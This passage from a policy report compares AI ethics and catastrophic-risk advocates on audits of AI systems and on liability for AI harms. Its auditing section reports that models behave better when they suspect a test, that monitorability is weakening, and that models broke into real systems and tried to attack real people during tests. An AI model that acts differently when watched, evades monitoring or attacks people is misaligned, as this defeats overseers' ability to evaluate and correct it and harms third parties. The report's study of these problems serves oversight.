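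With white-box access, the auditor can also study the model's weights and the calculations behind each answer. A computer can then search for wording that gets past the model's refusals, which works better than guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to check for abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside the box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

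The paper is one of the better signs that the camps need the same thing here. It appeared at FAccT, the ethics camp's conference, and lists fairness among its subjects. Its co-authors include Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

Auditors can learn things from company records that they would not learn from prompting a model or examining its weights. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth only because, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, it noticed a set that the first scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.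 No audit firm could read that many, so an auditor would have to rely on software to choose what to read, possibly software built by the company under audit.

### What auditors reported in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit. They also interviewed ten leaders in the field. One interviewee, who ran internal audits at a social media company, said there were "literally no standards".

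Only 7% of auditors used a standardized framework and set of tools. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 80% had recommended changes that the company never made, and 65% could not get a commitment to fix problems by a set date. No internal auditor reported lacking access to the data or technical details, but 58% of contractors and 50% of fully independent auditors did.

Most auditors (82%) agreed in principle that at least some of their documentation should be public. Yet when the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, only seven provided documentation and four provided results. Several said client confidentiality prevented disclosure.

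About 77% of them assessed accuracy and fairness, and 51% checked whether people harmed by the system had a way to report the harm. Fewer than 40% tested whether the system could withstand deliberate misuse, which catastrophic-risk advocates would consider the main point of an audit.

The samples are small and mostly American, and the survey came out before ChatGPT, so it can't show how people audit frontier models now. But it is good evidence that auditors without legal powers had trouble getting information and even more trouble getting anyone to act on it.

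About 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits: 53% only for high-stakes systems and 42% for all systems. On publication, 42% wanted the full code, methods and results released, while 39% wanted only the key figures released. Auditors stand to earn money from mandatory audits, but nearly two-thirds of the respondents had never done an audit.

### New York City's experiment

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also notify candidates and post a summary of the audit, including the data sources and impact ratios, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

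Only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months, according to a 2024 study by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. Employers that use no such tool have nothing to audit, so this isn't a compliance rate, but it is still a tiny number for a city the size of New York.

The penalties may help explain it. They start at $500 for a first violation, so an employer might well decide that publishing evidence of discrimination is riskier than being fined. The law also requires employers to have a tool audited before they use it, but doesn't require a good result. An employer could post an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

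The rules leave much of the auditor's work undefined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor may examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. The rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

Even the required calculation can miss discrimination. For tools that give each candidate a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above it, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that neither this measure nor the city's earlier proposal to compare average scores can reliably detect bias, because neither accounts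 for the full distribution of scores.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also describe problems with the reliability of employers' data and the range of groups the law covers. A tool that rejected everyone over 50 could pass an audit, because the law requires audits to cover only sex and race or ethnicity. Both papers come from companies that sell auditing services and would benefit from stricter rules, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

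Mandatory audits can still be useful. The law put 19 audits on the public record, whereas few auditors in the 2022 survey could show anyone their results. A revised law with larger fines, a defined scope and a better measure would avoid the faults researchers have found so far.

### Outside tests of frontier models

Frontier developers already let some outsiders test their models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 systems, including their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. AISI tests leading models before and after release, and companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 includes METR's assessment of the model's capabilities, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz,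 2026).

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access, and none of the three state frontier laws requires that. (Testing a released model without permission carries the risks that led to the 2024 safe harbor letter.) A government institute is more independent than a contractor because it doesn't need the developer's money, but it still needs the developer's cooperation.

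Recent proposals would make outside checks more regular, as the *AI 2027* team and its opponents asked in their 2025 joint essay. The 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would also have had the federal government license and oversee the auditors, called "independent verification organizations", which large frontier developers would then hire, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Virginia has passed a law telling officials to study whether such a system is feasible. Licensing would let the government remove an auditor that was too easy on its clients, though each developer would still choose its own auditor from those licensed.

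### When a model suspects a test

Evaluators fear that AI models that have learned what tests look like may behave better in them than in ordinary use, even if the developer didn't plan it. Volkswagen did something similar on purpose when it sold diesel cars whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during the test.

In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The figure comes from research that AISI published on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

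Awareness of a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic tried to measure its effect by examining the model's internal workings during its own audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

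One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it rests on one artificial task.

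This is a problem only for tests that run the model. A bias audit of last year's hiring decisions can't be fooled this way, because those decisions are already on file, and neither can an auditor reading a company's test logs. An auditor who runs the model has two partial solutions. One is white-box access, since Anthropic got its 43% figure by looking inside the model. The other is to give a bad result more weight than a good one. AISI's investigators took this approach after Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during the July test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real.

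### What Illinois will require

Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits of whether large frontier developers comply with one of its sections. That section contains duties much like California's on safety frameworks, model reports and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audits don't have to cover them.

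A developer may choose its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract with technical experts in frontier model safety. It has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict the auditor's notes and copies.

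The auditor's report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the audit's methods, name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, which it redacts itself on the same grounds as in California. State officials also get the redacted copy, and DLA Piper found no provision explicitly entitling them to the full one. A developer that skips its audit faces the same fines as for other violations of the law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

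| Audit or test | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's study of risk scores | ProPublica | ProPublica | ProPublica | ProPublica |
| AISI tests of frontier models | The institute, if the developer cooperates | UK government | The institute | The institute and the developer |
| Local Law 144 | Employer | Employer | City rules, with gaps for the auditor to fill | Employer, in summary |
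| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | The law and the developer's own framework | Developer, with its own redactions |

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for its ability to help with a pathogen, without specifying how. The auditor asks for the logs and finds that staff put 20 questions to the model two days before release. The developer has kept its promise, and the law gives the auditor no standard for deciding that 20 questions were too few. The auditor can still describe the testing in the report, which might embarrass the developer into doing better next year. A developer with a demanding framework also has more ways to fail its audit than one with an easy framework.

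### Do audits help the companies they examine?

The AI Now Institute, which belongs to the ethics camp, argues in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that audits risk entrenching the power of large technology companies. A rich company can treat an audit as a routine business expense. A clean report then makes the product look legitimate and weakens the case for rules that would forbid certain uses.

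The AI Now Institute also objects to the influence of technology companies and consulting firms on the field. Technology companies have created auditing tools and licensed them to others. When Europe required audits of large platforms without specifying a method, the consulting firm Deloitte proposed using its own. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) similarly describes a field driven by traditional auditors, standards-setting, share prices and venture capital. Academics and affected communities do much of the work of finding harm but have the least money for it.

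A related objection is that audits usually take a system's purpose for granted. For example, hiring software that predicts which applicants will work the most overtime could be equally accurate for men and women and still shut out people who care for children. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* considers audits necessary but warns that they can certify an unequal policy if they begin after an institution has chosen the objective.

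Only some of this applies to Illinois. Audits there can't crush small competitors, because the duty starts at $500 million in annual revenue. Companies did influence the terms, but they weren't simply writing their own rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from several parties, including Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the advocacy group Secure AI.

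It is also hard to show that audits displace stricter laws. California's SB 53 passed without requiring audits, and Governor Newsom still vetoed SB 7, a bill on software that manages workers. One state is not much evidence, but the veto suggests that opposition can block strict rules even without an audit requirement.

The point about legitimacy is stronger, because a developer that passes an audit of its own framework will surely advertise it. Still, the AI Now Institute doesn't reject every kind of inspection. It contrasts vague audits with regulators' investigations of whether a company broke a clear rule, such as the UK privacy regulator's inquiry into the face-recognition company Clearview AI. It also sees some promise in "governance audits", in which companies document how they make decisions and who oversees them. Illinois's review of internal controls is fairly close to that, except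 that the company can redact the report. In September 2026 the institute's co-director Amba Kak called for a structure "that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", according to the institute's press page. Illinois partly meets that demand, since a developer can't refuse an audit but can pick the auditor.

### Is the science ready?

Some people who fear catastrophe worry instead that nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model as safe. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to explain how auditing AI systems may become harder. If models recognize when they are being tested, a passed audit could falsely reassure the public. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards developed around company accounts, and no equivalent tradition exists for AI models.

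This is a good argument against a law that treats a passed capability test as proof of safety, but a much weaker one against compliance audits. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, on the dates it gave, is ordinary investigative work, and it would be worth doing even if the tests were poor. Waiting for the science to mature would also leave auditors without the access they need to improve it.

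The delay until 2028 helps a little. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says this leaves about a year and a half to build auditing expertise. That may be enough time to train people to inspect records, but it is probably too short to solve test awareness, which has become worse with recent models.

### Where the camps part

A single law could serve both camps, but it would have to provide for different kinds of audit. For every audit, it could bar financial ties between auditor and company, guarantee access to records, require publication and perhaps have a public body, rather than the company, choose the auditor. Both camps have reasons to want all of these rules. The law would also need separate criteria for each kind of audit, because an expert on pathogens has no special skill in judging a hiring tool, and a frontier developer may not have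 the data of the employer using that tool.

The two camps would also want different sets of organizations audited. Catastrophic-risk advocates can concentrate on a handful of developers. Ethics advocates need audits of the many employers, landlords, hospitals and police forces that use AI. In the 2022 survey, 86% of respondents held both the vendor and its client responsible for bias. About 73% wanted regulators who specialize by industry, which a single office for frontier AI, like the one New York is setting up, would not provide.

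The two camps would probably also disagree about licensing auditors. Licensing appeals to people who worry about incompetent auditors handling dangerous models and about leaks of weights or weapons-related findings. The people surveyed in 2022 ranked formal accreditation among their lowest priorities. If only licensed firms had a right to inside access, journalists and community groups would have to test from outside, as ProPublica did.

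The camps also disagree about whether audit reports should be confidential or public, and Illinois doesn't guarantee that even an official will read the full version. A joint law could allow redactions about dangerous capabilities but forbid them for findings about discrimination, since publishing a hiring tool's impact ratios would not help anyone build a weapon.

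## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm?

AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates both want developers to pay for the harm their systems cause. Catastrophic-risk advocates mainly want the prospect of enormous damages to make developers careful, while ethics advocates mainly want injured people to get compensation, whether from the developer or from the employer, landlord or police force that used its system. The federal AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems as they sue over faulty products, has supporters in both camps. It hasn't passed, so plaintiffs rely on older law, and courts have not settled how much of it applies to a chatbot.

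### Three grounds for a lawsuit

Suppose a clinic's website has a chatbot that tells patients how urgent their symptoms are. A start-up built the chatbot on a large developer's model. A woman describes the first signs of a stroke, the chatbot tells her to rest, and by the time she reaches a hospital she has lost the use of an arm.

Someone harmed by a model's advice in a medical emergency could sue the developer for negligence, arguing that a careful company would have tested the model on such emergencies. Thorough records and a clean audit would help the developer's defense. If the developer did everything a careful company would do and the model still gave terrible advice, the lawsuit would fail.

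Under product liability, she would argue that the model was defective. American courts often test this by asking whether a product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or whether its maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a suit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents rely on the first test.

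Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would let a victim recover damages without proving carelessness or a defect. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives as examples blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbor's hand, its owner must pay, even if the fence was good. Weil wants the law to treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

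Even then, the woman would have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused her injury, and the developer might find a doctor to testify that she would have lost the use of her arm anyway. The companies hold the records of what the chatbot told her, and asking it the same question again proves little because it may answer differently.

She also has to decide whom to sue, and each possible defendant can blame the others. The start-up may have instructed the model to avoid alarming people, and the clinic may have ignored a warning that the chatbot wasn't fit for emergencies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms that can do little to test the underlying model.

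The terms of service may send an injured user to private arbitration instead of a jury, but companies don't always succeed in enforcing them. Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' antitrust claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, although the judge dismissed the antitrust claim itself.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars and power tools. If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, or that its answers are speech, an injured person may have to sue for negligence instead.

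The best-known ruling concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her order, which held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under that approach, a family could sue over a design that makes software pose as a real person, but might not be able to sue over the ideas in one of its messages.

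The ruling is useful to other families but doesn't decide their cases. The Dispatch explains that a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties then settled before the court reached the merits, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the product question as still open.

OpenAI is also disputing whether ChatGPT is a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court grouped twelve suits against the company in February 2026, and that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. Five of the eight cases described in the request to group the suits claim wrongful death, involving people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In October OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three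 suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google has made a similar argument in a suit by a father whose son died by suicide.

No court appears to have resolved the question in 2026. Conway's distinction seems sensible, but it is hard to apply to a language model because the design produces the words. If a company trains a chatbot to agree with its users and the chatbot then agrees with a suicidal teenager, both sides can claim the distinction favors them.

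### When the damage is more than a company can pay

Weil has also made the fullest case for using liability to reduce catastrophic risk. AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) introduces Weil as a specialist in climate law. Weil's argument resembles the one for making polluters pay, since a company has a reason to reduce the danger it creates if it bears the full cost of that danger.

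Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, can't make a developer pay for all the harm it causes when that harm exceeds what the developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion is about to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, but the developer can't pay more than its $200 billion, so its own expected cost is only $200 million. The remaining $800 million of expected loss falls on other people.

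Suppose a $500 million safeguard would remove the danger completely. Buying it would make the public much better off but the developer's shareholders worse off. Switching from negligence to strict liability would not change this. A worse disaster would not change it either, because the developer would still lose at most $200 billion, and no one could sue after an extinction.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the missing money earlier, through punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victim lost. A court would award them after a near miss, meaning an accident small enough for the developer to pay for but caused by conduct that could have led to catastrophe. If the developer in the example also had a 1% chance of causing such an accident, punitive damages of $80 billion would close the gap, because 1% of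 $80 billion is $800 million.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). If the developer had to buy another $300 billion of coverage, victims could collect up to $500 billion and the expected payment would rise to $500 million. The insurer would charge for its share in advance and would want to inspect the developer's precautions before setting a price. But insurers probably wouldn't sell that much coverage or know how to price a disaster that has never happened.

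### Objections to Weil's plan

One objection is that developers would learn to prevent the small accidents that cost them money without reducing the catastrophic danger. Weil accepts that this could happen. A reply to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the two dangers are correlated. A model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company would probably lead to heavy punitive damages, because preventing such escapes should also reduce the chance of a much worse one. A chatbot that libels a politician would lead to little or none. This is a good answer if courts can tell which accidents are linked to catastrophic risk. Developers would also have a strong new reason to hide near misses, so the plan needs mandatory incident reporting to work.

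The size of the award is a harder problem. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, punitive damages of $80 billion would be 8,000 times as much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's loss would satisfy the Constitution. An earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), gives Weil some support because the Court considered the harm that the defendant's conduct might have caused, but it falls far short of supporting an $80 billion award.

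A jury would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If it accepted 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award in the example would fall from $80 billion to $8 billion. A jury that put the chance near zero, as ethics advocates generally do, would award almost nothing. Under the plan, courts would therefore have to settle the factual question that most divides the two camps. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that most critics doubt either that the catastrophic risk is real or that the plan is politically possible, and that few who accept the risk object to the plan on its merits.

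Some people who take the risk seriously prefer regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill the gap until an agency can write proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Liability also has the advantage of not requiring anyone in government to know which precaution is best. But a regulator can stop a dangerous release before it happens, while a court usually acts afterward, which is a strong reason not to rely on liability alone for a catastrophe nobody recovers from.

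Another objection is that strict liability would discourage innovation. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they do, so a technology worth having should survive it. But a developer that cures a disease keeps only a small part of the benefit, and under this rule it would pay for all of the harm, so it might hold back a model that would do more good than harm. The same is true of drug companies and carmakers, however, and few people conclude that they should be exempt from lawsuits.

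### When the loss is too small to sue over

Ethics advocates often face the opposite problem. Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly charges a million customers $50 each. The total loss is $50 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $50, so the bank may pay nothing. If fixing the chatbot would cost $5 million, the bank saves money by leaving it broken. Neither punitive damages after near misses nor catastrophe insurance would help these customers.

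A class action can cover all million customers, but a company can often prevent one by banning class actions in its arbitration clause. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in tax on a phone that the company had advertised as free. The state attorney general can still sue, having never agreed to the bank's terms of service. If the state's consumer law allowed a $200 penalty for each violation, the attorney general could ask for $200 million, which would give the bank a strong reason to make the cheap fix.

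Discrimination can cost each victim a lot of money and still lead to few lawsuits, because most rejected applicants never learn why software turned them down. Derek Mobley sued the hiring-software company Workday, saying that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that it discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. The next year the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating. Private suits like this have become more important since April 2025, when an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement against policies that have unequal effects without provable intent.

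Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. He sued the city and settled in 2024 for $300,000 and new limits on how its police use the technology. The city was the natural defendant, not the software's maker, because the police had treated a weak lead as proof. A law that makes only developers pay would do little for someone in his position.

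### What the states say about OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits, share the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. All but Arizona's attorney general are Republicans. The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out.

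The states' complaints against OpenAI combine the two camps' concerns to an unusual degree. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, fed users' paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI created rogue models that hacked other companies and lied to users. Idaho's complaint lists lost loved ones and cyberattacks alongside "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

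These are consumer-protection suits, so the states can largely avoid the argument over whether a chatbot is a product. The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking that it tested ChatGPT adequately for safety. This approach makes the suits easier to bring but limits what they can achieve, because it is harder to accuse a company of deception if it is frank about a danger. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants policies that apply to all AI companies. Many of the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, although the states doubt that the new version is safer.

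Florida had sued first, in June, naming both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026) writes in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that other plaintiffs will likely model their cases on that suit, and that it shows lawmakers which chatbot behavior to forbid. Florida's attorney general has since asked for a law with heavy fines and payments to victims when a chatbot plays a role in a crime, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. California's November suit over the Hugging Face break-in comes closest to what catastrophic-risk advocates fear.

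The states have reason to expect a settlement, since their cases against Meta ended in August 2026 with an $18 billion deal and new protections for children. Private plaintiffs also keep suing. In the same week that the eight states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three new suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle the dispute over whether chatbots are products under federal law by defining AI systems as products. According to a summary of the bill, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in design, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill would also restrict unfair waivers of liability.

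The bill would let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue, so it would help both the stroke patient and the bank's million customers. Plaintiffs would have four years to sue. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which the National Law Review says could raise constitutional concerns about fairness to the companies. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

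Most of the bill's supporters work on present harms, including Fairplay for Kids, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent Megan Garcia. Another supporter is the trial lawyers' association, whose members would earn money from the lawsuits. The Senate Judiciary Committee also lists Encode, which works on both camps' concerns, as an endorser. Encode's endorsement alone is weak evidence of support from the catastrophic-risk side, but the Future of Life Institute has since proposed a similar product liability bill for the states. That bill would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Courts would judge a model partly by how well people can control it and how rigorously the developer tested it before release.

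The clearest opposition comes from outside both camps. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

Ethics advocates have a reason to want more than this bill, which would generally make deployers liable only if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. An employer that bought a biased hiring tool and followed its instructions would probably not be liable under the bill, so rejected applicants would need to use civil-rights law to hold the employer liable.

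### Four other proposals

The SAFE AI Act's liability clause covers models' unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face would be an obvious plaintiff. A teenager who used ChatGPT would be a customer rather than a third party, so the clause might not help his family. The clause suits catastrophic-risk advocates much better than ethics advocates. Senators from both parties have also called for makers and users of advanced models to be held criminally liable, hoping to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

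In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by emerging AI systems to sue developers. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The House draft addresses the ethics camp's demand for access to the courts, but catastrophic-risk advocates could also use the right to sue after an accident short of a catastrophe.

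The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in 2022. Injured people would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault caused the harmful output. The Future of Life Institute (2023) thought this too weak. It asked for strict liability for general-purpose AI and wanted the law to cover systemic and nonphysical harms, in order to protect people's fundamental rights. The consumer organization BEUC also complained that consumers would struggle to prove fault, a rare case of groups from both sides criticizing the same text for much the same reason. The Commission moved to withdraw the directive in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europe's revised product liability rules count software as a product and apply to products sold from December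 9, 2026.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have moved in the other direction by creating a liability safe harbor. The attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI systems, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill's main backer was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI and fits neither camp neatly. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act offered developers similar protection in return for disclosing how they train and specify their models, as described in VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

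Supporters can argue that a company will accept demanding standards if it gets something in return. That might be a fair trade if the certifiers were strict and independent, but they would compete for developers' business. LawAI's commentary argues from the catastrophic-risk side that developers should ask what would make a system safe, not which boxes they must check. The concern for ethics advocates is more immediate, because Garcia would have had a harder case to prove if Character.AI had held a certificate.

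| Proposal | Who would pay | What the injured person would have to show | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | Careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | No minimum number of victims |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers | An unintended action by the model | Harm to third parties |
| House draft, October 2026 | Developers | Less than current law requires | Harm from emerging AI systems |
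| EU AI Liability Directive | Companies at fault, including users of a system | Fault, with help in proving cause | Whatever national law compensates |
| California SB 813 | Developers | More than usual if the developer holds a certificate | Injury and property damage |

### Where the camps part

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) sorts liability proposals by whether they assign blame and deter harm, use markets to govern companies, or bring quick relief to victims. Weil's plan relies on deterrence and insurance markets. Garcia's lawyers also want deterrence, along with relief for people whose injuries are already documented.

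The two camps can agree on specific text for only one kind of case, where a developer's chatbot physically injures someone and a court treats the chatbot as a defective product. That agreement would have helped Garcia, but it weakens once a bill has to specify the liability standard, who can be sued and which harms are covered.

Answers to this question can differ widely. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill would impose strict liability on frontier developers, but only for at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. It is broader than California's SB 53 in one respect, because deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months. A developer whose chatbot caused 100 separate suicides in a year would be liable, but 60 would not be enough under this bill. The bill would override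 arbitration clauses, which ethics advocates have wanted for years, but it exempts the employers, landlords and hospitals that deploy AI.

The bill doesn't fully serve the catastrophic-risk camp either, because strict liability for catastrophes alone is weakest in the cases that worry its supporters most. It has no compulsory insurance and no extra damages after near misses, so the developer in the trillion-dollar example would still expect to pay only $200 million, unless other developers in the chain had to share the cost.

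As written, the bill doesn't require AI ethics or catastrophic-risk advocates to give anything up, since it leaves negligence, product liability and other claims intact. The conflict between them would arise in negotiations, where developers might accept strict liability for disasters they consider very unlikely in return for protection from the lawsuits they face every month. If catastrophic-risk advocates took that deal, it would hurt the families now suing OpenAI.

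The camps also mean different things by holding a company responsible. Catastrophic-risk advocates who see developers as trapped by competition can still support strict liability, because it makes dangerous conduct more expensive without requiring proof of wrongdoing. Many ethics advocates want a court to find that a company did wrong and order it to stop, which an insurance payout wouldn't do.

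## Do the two camps campaign together, and who objects?

AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates campaign together most easily when defending state AI laws against Congress and the White House, and have found it harder to unite behind a federal law. In September 2026, 20 organizations asked the Senate for binding safety standards for advanced AI, but the main AI ethics institutes and civil-rights groups did not sign. Each camp also has critics who think the shared measures are the wrong ones to ask for, or far too weak.

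### The September 2026 letter

In mid-September senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days after that report, a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published the letter, which contains three demands:

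- The government, and not AI companies, must set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI.
- Independent outsiders must evaluate advanced models, and the audits must be mandatory.
- Congress must set a floor and leave states free to add stricter rules.

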